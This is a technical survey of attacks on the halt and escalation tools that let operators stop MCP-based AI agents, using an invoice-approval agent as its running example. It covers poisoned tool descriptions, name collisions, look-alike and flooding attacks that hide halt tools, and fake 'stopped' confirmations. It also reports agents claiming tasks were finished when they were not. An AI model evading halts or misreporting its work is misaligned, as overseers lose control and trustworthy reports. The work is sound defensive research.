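| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% |

Even without the prompt, agents missed real emergencies far more often than attackers suppressed a response. The invoice agent's equivalent of blanket caution would be an instruction to halt whenever anything looks odd. That instruction might offset a description that discourages halting, but it would bring back the needless tickets described earlier.

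The researchers prefer a more selective defence, which labels untrusted text as such, searches it for suspicious patterns and, if it finds any, sends consequential tool calls to a human. With this defence, no attack succeeded against Haiku, but Haiku still failed to act in 35% of the urgent, attack-free cases. The one attack that had worked on Sonnet before worked again; its wording matched none of the patterns.

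Yusuf and colleagues prove that the check on calls works when the text matches a pattern and the attack needs a consequential call to succeed. Suppression needs no call, so the proof does not cover it. Marking untrusted text probably caused Haiku's improvement on these cases. Marking a tool definition the same way would be awkward, because the model has to follow parts of the definition to use the tool.

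### Scanning descriptions before the model reads them

If suppression leaves no call to inspect, a defender can inspect the tool descriptions instead. Trail of Bits and Wang et al. both recommend scanning descriptions before they reach the model. Shaikh and Montaruli found no such scanning in the code of the frameworks they studied. They then wrote a scanner that searches for known patterns, which rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

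Those error rates would be a problem for anyone scanning a large catalogue. If ten out of 10,000 descriptions were hostile (an invented proportion), the scanner would catch four or five and raise about 720 false alarms. Somebody would have to read around 160 flagged descriptions for each attack it caught. An operator with only three servers can read every description in full.

Scanners that use a language model can judge meaning as well as wording, but attackers can tune their text to evade them. Li and colleagues tested two detectors with o1-mini. One flagged 17.2% of the handwritten attacks and 1.0% of the tuned ones, while the other flagged 77.4% and 31.4%. The researchers note that detection improves when the scanner uses a stronger model, so scanners built on 2026 models may do better.

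Field results reveal little about how many attacks a scanner misses. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports a search of descriptions in four public registries for suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels. The search flagged 18 servers, most of which were demonstrations. The low number could mean that attacks are rare or that real attackers avoid those phrases.

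General-purpose scanners may be especially weak against suppression, since a false rule about stopping can read like ordinary documentation. A host could add a narrower check that holds any outside definition mentioning `halt_task`, escalation or the conditions for ending a run until the operator reviews it. The notes server, for example, has no good reason to mention any of these. Some harmless tools would trigger the check, such as one that stops a timer, and an attacker could avoid it by paraphrasing. Nobody appears to have measured how well such a check works.

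When a scan finds a suspicious description, the operator has to remove the text. Blocking calls to the notes server is not enough, because the description can mislead the agent even if the agent never calls that server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of shadowing, where revoking only the server that supplied the description fails to stop the attack. The operator should disconnect the server and start a new run, since the old conversation may contain decisions that the model based on the false rule. Trail of Bits' advice to disable servers that an agent doesn't need would have kept the notes server out of the invoice run.

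## Look-alike tools that receive calls meant for the halt tool

An attacker who controls the notes server could divert the invoice agent's halt call by offering a tool that resembles `halt_task`. When the agent found the forty changed bank accounts, it would call the look-alike, and the operator's control server would not receive the call. MCP does not check that a tool does what its name suggests. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that the model interprets a tool by its declared metadata, not by what its code does.

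A look-alike tool can receive the halt call because of a name collision or a selection failure. In a name collision, the model chooses correctly, but the host sends the call to another server's tool of the same name. This lowers r in the first section's notation. In a selection failure, the model picks the imitation, which lowers c. A better model might pick the imitation less often, but it can't prevent a collision, which happens after the model has chosen.

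### When two servers use the same name

To route a call, the host must find which server offers the tool that the model named. A simple host keeps one table for all its servers, with a single entry per tool name. If a second server registers `halt_task`, its entry replaces the first. Nothing crashes, and every later call to `halt_task` goes to the second server.

Calls can reach the wrong tool without an attacker. In *I Wired 8 MCP Servers Into One Claude Agent*, the developer Ken Imoto describes connecting servers with 87 tools in total. Three tool names (`search`, `create_issue` and `list_files`) were each used by two servers. He noticed after six days, when he asked for a recent paper and the agent searched his private notes instead of the web. The agent had also filed an issue he meant for GitHub in a client's project. He reports that 22% of calls reached the wrong server.

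Imoto says the last definition loaded always won, but two details in his account don't fit that rule. He reports that `search` sometimes reached one server and sometimes the other, which a fixed loading order would not produce. He also found the duplicates in a list of registered tools, where an overwritten definition should no longer appear. He published no logs, and nobody seems to have confirmed the result. His post is believable evidence that accidental collisions happen and can go unnoticed for days, but it is weak evidence about which definition wins.

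*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports a controlled test of the same problem. The researchers compared the tool the model chose, according to OpenAI's logs, with the tool the host ran. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one that came first in its list, whichever the model had chosen. The model could tell the two apart because Cursor showed it each tool's name with the server's name attached, but Cursor ignored the server's name when it made the call. The researchers repeated their experiments in Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, but report this fault only for Cursor, which may have fixed it since.

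Cursor's list follows the order of the servers in its configuration file. An operator could therefore protect `halt_task` there by listing the control server first. In a host that uses the last definition, the same order would send the call to the notes server. An operator who doesn't know which rule a host follows can't rely on the order.

A collision is also hard to catch by reading descriptions. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* notes that a collision needs no instructions to the model, so a keyword filter has nothing to inspect. The scanners in the previous section would probably pass a second `halt_task` with an ordinary description. An approval prompt that shows only the tool's name would also look right.

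A call can also go to the wrong tool when the right one disappears. None of the four hosts in the *First Look* study checked that the tool a model named was still in the current list. If a user reopened an old conversation after a server had gone, the model could pick one of that server's tools from the history. The call failed, and the model sometimes responded by choosing a wrong tool. If the control server disconnected during the invoice run, a call to `halt_task` would fail, and the agent might then try the most similar tool, which could belong to the notes server.

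### When the agent picks the imitation

If the look-alike and the halt tool have different names, the model selects which one to call. *ToolTweak* (2025), a paper on manipulating that selection, compares such attacks to jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In both cases the attacker wants the model to produce particular words, in this case a tool's name.

An imitation can resemble the genuine tool in its wording or description. Shen and colleagues also list names spelled with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes a copy whose name only adds a version number, so an agent could reasonably mistake it for an update.

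In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents called a malicious tool that was made to look appealing. The attacker controlled only the tool's name, description and parameter schema, and could not change the agent's instructions. Unlike the poisoned descriptions in the previous section, this metadata did not have to contain commands for the model. The tests simulated ten kinds of work, such as managing investments. The attacker knew the agent's field and available tools in the targeted version of the attack, but neither in the untargeted version.

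| Model | Targeted | Targeted, under MCP | Untargeted | Untargeted, under MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 88.2% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 81.1% | 23.1% | 20.3% |

The attacker's knowledge made a large difference for the last two models. An attacker who wants to intercept a halt call probably already knows much of what it needs, because anyone can guess what a halt tool does and roughly what it is called without reading its definition.

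These figures count calls to the malicious tool, whether or not the agent also used the genuine ones. Outside the MCP tests, agents under targeted attack still completed between 86% and almost 100% of their tasks. That would be somewhat reassuring for most tools, since the user still gets the work done, but less so for a halt tool, because an agent that is told the run is over has little reason to call a second halt tool.

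Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a related attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. The attacker added one malicious tool to a library of either 199 or 9,650 genuine tools. The attacker knew which task to target but could not see the library, query the model or read the users' exact requests. The researchers tested the attack on seven tasks in each library, with 100 wordings of each task.

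Without the attack, the eight models tested picked a correct tool 87–100% of the time. Under attack, they picked the malicious tool 70–100% of the time, depending on the model, the library and the version of the attack. GPT-4o picked it 84–96% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, the most resistant model, picked it 70–83% of the time.

The researchers also tried two defences that train a model to ignore planted instructions, and neither worked. A version of the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against one of them. A detector that looks for improbable text missed 86% of the malicious tools that a language model wrote.

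The experiment's prompt favoured the attacker by requiring the model to name exactly one tool and say nothing else, so the model could not ask which tool was genuine or decline to use either. Resemblance alone achieved little. In one test with GPT-4o, a malicious tool whose description only fitted the request always made the short list of five, but the model chose it just 5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick.

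Cruder attacks using five kinds of handwritten instruction also did worse. They succeeded against GPT-4o between 0.4% and 32% of the time, partly because the system that shortlists tools seldom included the tools containing these instructions. The invoice agent would not have that protection if its host showed the model every tool from all three servers.

Neither study tested models from 2026. Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly all the poisoned descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but a fake halt tool can have an attractive description that contains no suspicious instructions. It's therefore unclear whether those models would choose the real halt tool over a plausible imitation.

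### Tests in Claude Desktop, OpenAI and Cursor

Two benchmarks have tested imitation in MCP systems. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran each attack in *MCPSECBENCH* 15 times on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI setup with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
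|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a nearly identical name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server that copies a trusted server's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool with a description written to fit the request closely | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |

Fifteen successes in fifteen runs could still come from an attack with a true success rate of about 78%. The first row's result is also hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' observation that Cursor appeared to choose at random between tools with similar names. One transcript includes Cursor's explanation that the two descriptions were identical and its choice was arbitrary. A random choice would pick the malicious tool about half the time, so the chance of picking it 15 times in a row is about 1 in 33,000. Either the choice wasn't random or the benchmark can record a success without Cursor picking the malicious tool every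 time.

Yang and colleagues then added two defences that check for suspicious behaviour while the agent runs. On average across the three platforms, one blocked the tool with a nearly identical name in 20% of attempts and the other in 11%. All the blocks occurred in the OpenAI setup.

Shadowing worked less often in these tests. The test required one tool to run straight after another, and Cursor restricts such sequences, so its low figure doesn't mean that it recognised the attack.

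In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger imitation, which shares the genuine tool's name and claims that the original is out of date. In ten runs on each of four genuine tools, it succeeded 80–100% of the time. A tool that only presented itself as the best option succeeded 50–90% of the time. Shadowing, which they tried on two tools, succeeded 70% and 80% of the time.

Guo and colleagues do not name the host or model behind these figures, so readers can't use them to compare the safety of different hosts. They also counted a run as a success if its result matched the attacker's aim, even without a call to the malicious tool. The gap between imitation and shadowing is small for so few runs, but Yang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. A defence of `halt_task` that looks only for descriptions discouraging its use would miss imitation, which may work at least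 as well as shadowing.

Neither benchmark imitated a halt tool. The agents in these tests were getting a file checked or looking up a weather forecast, and had little reason to be careful about which tool they used. An operator could give the invoice agent a reason to be careful by including the halt tool's exact name in its instructions. That might prevent many selection failures, although nobody appears to have measured the effect. It would not prevent a collision, because the imitation would have the same name.

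### Why a misrouted halt is easy to miss

An imitation of an everyday tool has to keep producing acceptable results, or its users will investigate. In September 2025, Koi Security disclosed that a package called postmark-mcp, which passed for the email company Postmark's own MCP server, was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Its early versions worked normally, and the later version that added the copying still sent every email as requested.

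In the Postmark case, users installed the fake server in place of the genuine one, so the attack, unlike those above, did not need the model or the host to choose wrongly. The equivalent for a halt tool would be a counterfeit control server. The invoice agent would then have only one `halt_task`, so checking for duplicate names would not detect the counterfeit.

A counterfeit `halt_task` is easier to pass off as real than a counterfeit email server, because it only has to return a short message and the operator has no stream of normal results to compare it with. Imoto found his collisions because a search came back empty and an issue appeared in the wrong project, but a halt tool's reply looks much the same whether it came from the right server or the wrong one.

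The operator also gets few chances to notice the misrouting. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one run in twenty calls for a halt and the company runs the agent once a day. Even if the agent tries to halt every time it should, the first misrouted call would come after about twenty days on average. By comparison, Imoto took six days to notice a fault in tools he used for regular work.

Generic names make accidents more likely. Imoto's collisions involved the names that most developers would pick first, and `stop` would be a similarly obvious name for a halt tool. A music player, a timer and a background-job manager could all offer a tool with that name. An agent that meant to end its own run might then stop a timer and carry on approving invoices. `halt_task` is less common, but a job scheduler might use it.

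Unlike suppression, misrouting leaves a halt call in the log. If the harness raises an alarm whenever a run continues after a halt call, the operator can catch a name collision the first time it happens. To catch a selection failure, in which the agent picks an imitation with a different name, the harness would also have to recognise that name as a kind of halt. This is harder when the attacker chose the name.

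An operator can test whether halt calls reach the genuine tool before a real emergency. After each change to the servers, the operator can start a harmless run, have the agent call `halt_task` and check that the process has ended, rather than relying on the tool's reply. The test is good at finding collisions, because a host with a fixed routing rule will misroute the call every time. It is less reliable for selection failures, since a model that picks the genuine tool in a short test could still pick the imitation halfway through a long run.

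### Whether a few vetted servers are enough

A company faces less risk if its agents use a few fixed servers that somebody has checked, rather than picking tools from an open catalogue. Mo and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both assume that an attacker can publish a tool where the agent will find it. With three servers, an operator can read every tool name in a few minutes. Imoto now has his agent refuse to start if two tools share a name, a check that he says takes three lines of code.

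Accidental collisions also become less likely with fewer servers, because each collision needs a pair of servers, and the number of pairs falls much faster than the number of servers. Imoto found three collisions among eight servers, which make 28 pairs. At that rate, a host with three servers, and so three pairs, would have about a one in three chance of a collision. Few of those collisions would involve the halt tool. This estimate is uncertain because the rate comes from one developer's setup.

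However, it is hard to keep servers unchanged. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, hosts often relaunch every configured server at startup without asking the user again. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* adds that a common launch command downloads the latest version each time if it is set to use it. The operator may therefore be running a different version from the one they checked. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a server that behaved well at first and then turned malicious succeeded in 73–93% of runs. The Postmark package changed in a similar way, so a careful review of an early version would have found nothing wrong.

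Someone else can also take over a listed server's address. *First Look* reports a mid-2025 check of the links in four public registries, which listed 52,539 servers. The check found 212 links to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. In another 304 cases, the maintainer had renamed the account, which left the old name free to claim. Whoever claimed one of these names could publish a new server at the address the registry still listed. These cases make up only about 1% of the listings, but a user who follows one of the links has no obvious sign that the owner has changed.

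The check for shared names catches two tools called `halt_task`, but not a second tool with a similar name. A person reading the list would probably notice an added version number, but could not see a look-alike letter from another alphabet. A check at startup also misses any tool that the notes server adds during the run.

A small set of vetted servers therefore protects well if the operator controls which version of each one runs and checks the tool names whenever the list changes. The invoice company has only three servers but does neither.

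## How a halt tool drops out of sight in a large catalogue

The invoice company could keep adding servers, for accounting, email and shipping, until its agent has 300 tools. The agent's host might then turn on tool retrieval, which shows the model only a few tools at each step. `halt_task` would still be installed and working, but the model could not call it at any step when the host left it out. This lowers v, defined in the first section as the probability that the model can see the halt tool.

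### How the host picks the short list

In the simplest kind of retrieval, the host picks the tools before the model starts work. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, describe a typical design, which works like this:

1. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the agent's own model, turns each tool's name and description into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
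2. The same network turns the request into an embedding.
3. The host scores each tool by how close its embedding is to the request's. The usual score is cosine similarity, which treats the two embeddings as arrows from a common point and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common.
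4. The host shows the model the k tools with the highest scores. The developer chooses k.

Write s(q, t) for the similarity between request q and tool t. Leaving ties aside, the model can see halt tool h only if fewer than k tools score higher:

number of tools t with s(q, t) > s(q, h) is less than k

Suppose that k is 5 and the operator asks the agent to reconcile last month's invoices. The scores here are invented.

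| Tool | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| `match_invoice` | 0.80 |
| `find_purchase_order` | 0.74 |
| `list_payments` | 0.69 |
| `approve_invoice` | 0.65 |
| `look_up_supplier` | 0.60 |
| `halt_task` | 0.15 |

Five tools score higher than `halt_task`, so the model never sees it. Raising k to 6 would help only if no other tool scored between 0.15 and 0.60. In a catalogue of 300, dozens of tools for ledgers, currencies and reports probably would.

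The retriever is working as designed here, since the request describes invoice work and ending a run has nothing to do with invoices. The reason to halt, forty changed bank accounts, appears later in the data, too late for a host that picks tools only once at the start. A host that picks tools again at every step might include the changed accounts in its query, but a tool for checking bank details would probably still score higher than one for ending the run.

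### What retrieval misses with no attacker

Nobody seems to have measured how often retrieval leaves out a halt tool. The closest evidence concerns other tools that a task needs but the request doesn't mention. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and shares, with more than 300 tools in total. To send a message, for instance, the agent might first have to unblock the contact. The table shows how often two models completed the tasks.

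| Tools the model could see | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55% | 42% |
| The 60 closest to the request | 28% | 25% |
| The 30 closest to the request | 13% | 11% |
| Those it found with a search tool | 37% | 26% |

Li and colleagues think retrieval did worse because it missed these unmentioned tools. This can't explain the whole drop, because the hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and a list of 30 can't include them all. They also used a small embedding model, and a better one might have found more. Still, a halt tool has less to do with the wording of a request than almost any other tool.

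A missing halt tool is also harder to notice than the gaps in this experiment. If retrieval drops a tool the task needs, the task fails and a developer may raise k. But ordinary tasks still succeed without `halt_task`, so a developer who tunes k on task success would see no reason to raise it.

### Why hosts don't show every tool

Showing the model every tool would keep the halt tool visible, but it costs money. The tool definitions in *ComplexMCP* took up about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), and the harness resent them at every step. A typical run called the model 12 times, so it sent about 360,000 tokens of definitions, though providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

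Long tool lists can also make agents worse at their work. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) defines tool-space interference as otherwise reasonable tools making an agent less effective when they are combined. The agent may take more steps, cost more or fail. The researchers surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found that most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten each offered more than 100. They also cite a finding that large tool sets lowered some models' performance by up to 85%.

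The effects measured in 2026 are smaller and less consistent. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of agents doing earth science, an agent with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than one with six and used 19% more tokens, although the score didn't fall steadily as the list grew. Claude Opus 4.5's score in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in scenarios with seven, but the scenarios with more tools may also have been harder in other ways. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) found that current models still do better without irrelevant tools. In contrast, Li and colleagues found that irrelevant tools clearly hurt GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.

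For a strong model with 300 tools, then, giving it the full list may do less harm than using a retriever that misses a needed tool. This probably doesn't hold for much larger catalogues. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that with more than 2,000 tools, retrieval by meaning did much better than giving the model the full list.

A larger k is a compromise, but it can make the model less accurate. In a test in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), when a keyword search returned 100 items instead of 10, the chance that they included something relevant rose from 94% to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50%.

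### When the agent has to search for the halt tool

Several products now let the model search for tools itself. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a system where the developer marks some tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the model's context at first. The model gets a search tool and writes its own queries as keywords or text patterns. Each search returns up to five tools by default, which the model can then call.

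This gives a halt tool a better chance, because an agent that wants to stop can search for a way to do it. The probability that it sees the tool becomes

v = P(the agent searches for a way to stop) × P(the search finds the halt tool)

The second factor could be close to 1 if the description uses ordinary words for stopping. The first is the main weakness, because the agents in the second section often kept working after they had seen that something was wrong. Here they would also need to take an extra step before they could consider the halt tool.

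Products differ in what the model can see before it searches. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that the model still sees the name and description of a function deferred on its own, but for a deferred MCP server it sees only the server's name and description. If the halt tool is on a deferred server called "operations" with a vague description, the agent might therefore have no hint that it can stop. Anthropic's system returns an empty list when a search matches nothing, and an agent could wrongly conclude from this that no halt tool exists.

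In a long run, an agent may have to find the halt tool more than once. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a tool the agent has found stays available until the software compacts the part of the conversation where the agent found it, replacing the old messages with something shorter. The agent then has to search again. If the invoice agent found `halt_task` on the first day of a long job, it might no longer have the tool when the odd bank accounts appeared.

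The original invoice agent, with three small servers, would probably see all its tools. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, loads every tool when there are fewer than roughly 30, and GitHub says it checks the count each time the user enters a prompt. The count includes tools from every server, so if the notes server added 50 more, it could push the total over the limit. Under its default settings, the host would then defer the control server's tools. This follows from the documented rule, though nobody appears to have tested it.

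### Hiding tools on purpose

Jawad and Brunel studied what they call a denial-of-visibility attack, in which an attacker fills the short list with other tools to keep the genuine ones off it. Unlike the attacks on tool selection in the previous section, this one doesn't have to make a malicious tool more appealing than the genuine ones, because the model has no genuine tool to compare it with.

The attacker can publish up to hundreds of tools in an open catalogue and write their names and descriptions. It cannot see the retriever, its results or the genuine tools, but it has examples of the kind of request it wants to affect. The attack achieves "top-k domination" of a request when the attacker's tools fill all k places on the short list. This happens when the attacker's k-th closest tool is closer to the request than every genuine tool.

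The attack works because people phrase the same need in similar ways, so their requests have similar embeddings. One description can be close to many of these requests, and a modest number of tools can cover a whole kind of task. The retriever selects tools only by similarity, without checking who published them or whether they work.

The main test used ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 tools, with k set to 5. Jawad and Brunel chose ten kinds of task, such as checking air quality or finding films, and tested each with 50 requests that they had not used to build the attack. On average, they added 145 malicious tools per task, about 1.2% of the catalogue. These tools filled all five places for 91% of requests, and the three models tested called a malicious tool 94.6–96.1% of the time. Adding 200 unrelated tools had almost no effect, so the number of added tools alone doesn't explain the result.

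The 1.2% is the share of malicious tools needed to hide the tools for one kind of task. Hiding the tools for all ten kinds could take around 1,450 malicious tools, or 12% of the catalogue, if each malicious tool worked for only one kind.

The attack also worked when the attacker prepared it with an embedding model different from the retriever's. These results come from 30 malicious tools on ToolBench.

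| Retriever's embedding model | Agent called a malicious tool | Malicious tools took all five places |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 93–95% | 86–87% |
| Cohere Embed v3 | 93–96% | 74–78% |
| ToolRet-BGE, trained to retrieve tools | 89–92% | 69–73% |

The domination figures for an attack of this size are uncertain. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model and 30 tools on ToolBench, one table in the paper gives 84–88%, but a breakdown by task averages about 41%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two are closer on how often the agent called a malicious tool, at 90–93% in the table and 79% in the breakdown.

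A longer list helps until the attacker adds more tools. An attack built for a list of five places took every place 82% of the time, but 52% of the time when the list had ten. The attacker needed 311 tools instead of 145 to get back to 82%.

Jawad and Brunel also tested six defences against 100 malicious tools, using GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | Agent called a malicious tool | Malicious tools took all five places |
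|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword matching as well as embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Favouring variety in the list | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Favouring publishers with a good reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

The filter changed nothing because the malicious descriptions contained no instructions. The limit per publisher worked best, but all the malicious tools came from one account. With two tools allowed per account, three accounts could fill five places again.

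### What flooding would do to a halt tool

None of the ten tasks involved a control tool. If the host picks tools by comparing them with the invoice request, genuine finance tools have already pushed `halt_task` off the list, so flooding would add little. An attack would matter more when an agent searches for a way to stop. `halt_task` should then be the closest genuine tool, so it would disappear only if the attacker's tools took every place on the list. The relevant figures for a halt tool are therefore the domination rates, not the main test's higher rates for calling a malicious tool.

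These results can't be applied directly to halt tools. Anthropic's built-in search matches keywords or patterns, while every retriever in these tests used embeddings, at least in part. An agent's searches for a way to stop may also be easier or harder to cover than requests about films. Domination tended to be rarer for tasks whose genuine tools were close to the requests, which suggests that a clearly worded halt description would be harder to displace. However, the link was weak and based on only ten tasks.

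Jawad and Brunel limit their claims to open catalogues, where anyone can publish with a free account or a cheap domain name. They exclude company catalogues that vet their publishers, because an attacker would first have to compromise a trusted publisher. Such compromises have happened with ordinary software. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code.

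An attacker using the notes server wouldn't need an open catalogue, because the company has already connected the server and a single MCP server can list hundreds of tools. An operator might notice that a notes server has 150 tools, but only if they checked. The limit per publisher should work better here than in an open catalogue, provided the host applies it to each server. The attacker has only one server, so they could take only two of the five search results, which would not be enough to hide `halt_task` from a search for it.

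### Keeping control tools out of retrieval

The simplest fix is to load `halt_task` and `escalate_to_human` at every step and use retrieval only for the other tools. Some products already allow this. Anthropic's interface loads a tool from the start unless the developer defers it. In Copilot CLI, a user can set a server's `deferTools` option to "never". Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, always loads a core set of tools. The company's *Tool Search* lists `clarify`, which is apparently for asking the user a question, among them.

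An operator who keeps the defaults might not get this protection. Copilot CLI can defer any connected server's tools, and OpenAI's Agents API defers MCP tools automatically when the model supports it. A developer using the Agents API could supply `halt_task` as an ordinary function, which loads from the start by default. OpenAI generally advises against mixing loaded and deferred functions, but an exception seems justified for a control tool.

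The usual advice about which tools to load would also leave out a halt tool. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded, and most runs never call `halt_task`. Operators should decide which control tools to keep loaded based on what would happen if each were missing.

Two control tools would take up little context. The 300-odd definitions in *ComplexMCP* averaged about 95 tokens each. A set of 58 tools in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At those sizes, two tools would use between about 200 and 1,900 tokens, at most 1% of a 200,000-token context window. A halt tool with no arguments should be near the low end. Two extra tools are also unlikely to confuse the model, since Anthropic says its models start to choose less well at 30–50 tools.

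Always loading the halt tool raises v to 1, or very close to it. In the first section's invented example, where a crowded catalogue left the tool in view a quarter of the time, the chance of a successful halt would rise from 0.2 back to 0.8. The agent would no longer have to search for the tool, so an attacker could not hide it by flooding the search results.

The model could still see `halt_task` and keep working, or pick a look-alike that a search returned. Deferring the notes server's tools may help a little by keeping a poisoned description out of the context until a search finds it. Loading a definition also doesn't affect where the host sends the call or whether the run ends when the call arrives.

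The host has to decide which tools are always loaded. If servers could set this for their own tools, the notes server could keep its descriptions in the context at every step.

The harness can also check the tool list before each call to the model and pause the run if the control server's `halt_task` is missing. This check takes a few lines of code and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When the search runs on the provider's computers, as in Anthropic's system, the host sends every definition with each request, including the deferred ones. The check therefore has to confirm both that `halt_task` is in the list and that it isn't marked as deferred.

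## False confirmations and forged stop requests

Keeping `halt_task` visible at every step lets the invoice agent call it, but the server that receives the call writes the result the agent sees. If the notes server's look-alike receives the call, it can return "run stopped" while the harness continues the run.

An attacker who can add text to the model's input can also forge the operator's stop request. A forged request ends a run that the operator wanted to continue, and an agent wary of forgeries may doubt genuine requests.

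### How little a confirmation proves

Returning false results is a known attack. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark that adds attacks to ordinary tasks, includes servers that tamper with what their functions return. But a confirmation can also mislead when no server is malicious.

An optional MCP extension for long jobs lets a server answer a call at once and do the work later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, dates the extension to the revision of 28 July 2026. Suppose the invoice agent starts such a job on the file server to mark a batch of invoices as approved, and the host tries to cancel it when the agent halts. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge the cancellation but may continue the job and even finish it normally. The host may delete its record of the job as soon as it has sent the cancellation, and it doesn't have to check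 on the job again.

Ordinary calls can also be reported as cancelled while they keep running. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, a cancellation on the newer type of connection cannot reach a request already under way. The program that made the call gets a "cancelled" error, but the server runs the request to completion. The host could therefore log an approval as cancelled even though it went through.

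These rules are reasonable, because a server can't always abandon a job halfway. But under them, an acknowledgement shows only that the server received the message. To learn whether the work has stopped, the operator has to check it directly, for instance by seeing whether the process is still running.

Agents seem to rely heavily on a result's status. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool doesn't supply the value they need. When the tool signalled an error, they made up a value at most 1.2% of the time. When it reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they made one up in 30–47% of cases, depending on the set-up. They did so less often after other silent failures, such as an empty result. The experiment didn't test whether agents believe a false confirmation that they have been stopped. However, the server writes the status itself,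 so a hostile server can always report success.

### Who relies on the result

After the agent reads the false result, what happens next depends on the harness. In Anthropic's loop, an agent that believes it has stopped will probably write a closing message, which ends the run. The only damage is then that anything else `halt_task` should have done, such as freezing the payment queue, doesn't happen. In Chen and colleagues' stricter harness, the run would continue, and the model would get another turn with the false result in its context. It might then go back to the invoices. Nobody appears to have tested what models do in that situation.

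Some companies have one agent supervise others. A supervising agent that read the invoice agent's transcript would find a halt call, a successful result and a closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that, without an attacker's help, claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, such claims accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents designed to announce completion explicitly. Language models that judged the transcripts tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. If an attacker also faked the tool result, the supervisor would have more evidence for the false claim and no reason to try a second stop.

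A dashboard can pass on the same mistake automatically. If it takes the status "stopped" from the tool result, it will remove the run from its list of active runs, and an alarm for runs that last too long may stop sounding. It can also apply a true status to the wrong run or version. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" after a genuine check had come back healthy, but the check was of the version already running, not the new fix. A genuine halt result from yesterday's invoice run would mislead in the same way, so a dashboard should match each result to a particular run.

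The operator often sees only what the agent or the dashboard reports. The same paper notes that coding agents working in the background return a report instead of a live record, and developers often read nothing else before they accept the work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed agents that had email, chat and control of their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. If the invoice company's operator believes a false "stopped", they won't revoke the agent's access to the ledger or ask the bank to hold its payments, and both steps become less useful with every hour of delay.

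### Fake escalations and forged approvals

If a look-alike tool intercepts an agent's call to `escalate_to_human`, no ticket reaches the person who should have made the decision. The effect depends on what the look-alike returns.

Suppose an agent holds forty invoices because the supplier's bank account has changed, and reports the problem through a fake halt tool. The tool might return a message that somebody will reply soon, leaving the agent waiting for a person who has never heard of the problem. The invoices stay unpaid, which protects the money but delays payment to an honest supplier if the new account is real. The operator can catch this by limiting how long the agent waits and comparing its escalations with the tickets that exist.

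The look-alike might instead return an approval of the new account number, and the agent goes ahead with what looks like permission. This is worse than if the agent had never asked, because an auditor will find both the question and an approval in the log and may look no further. To prevent this, the harness can block every payment to a changed account until the ticket system itself records an approval, so that text in a tool result cannot release the money.

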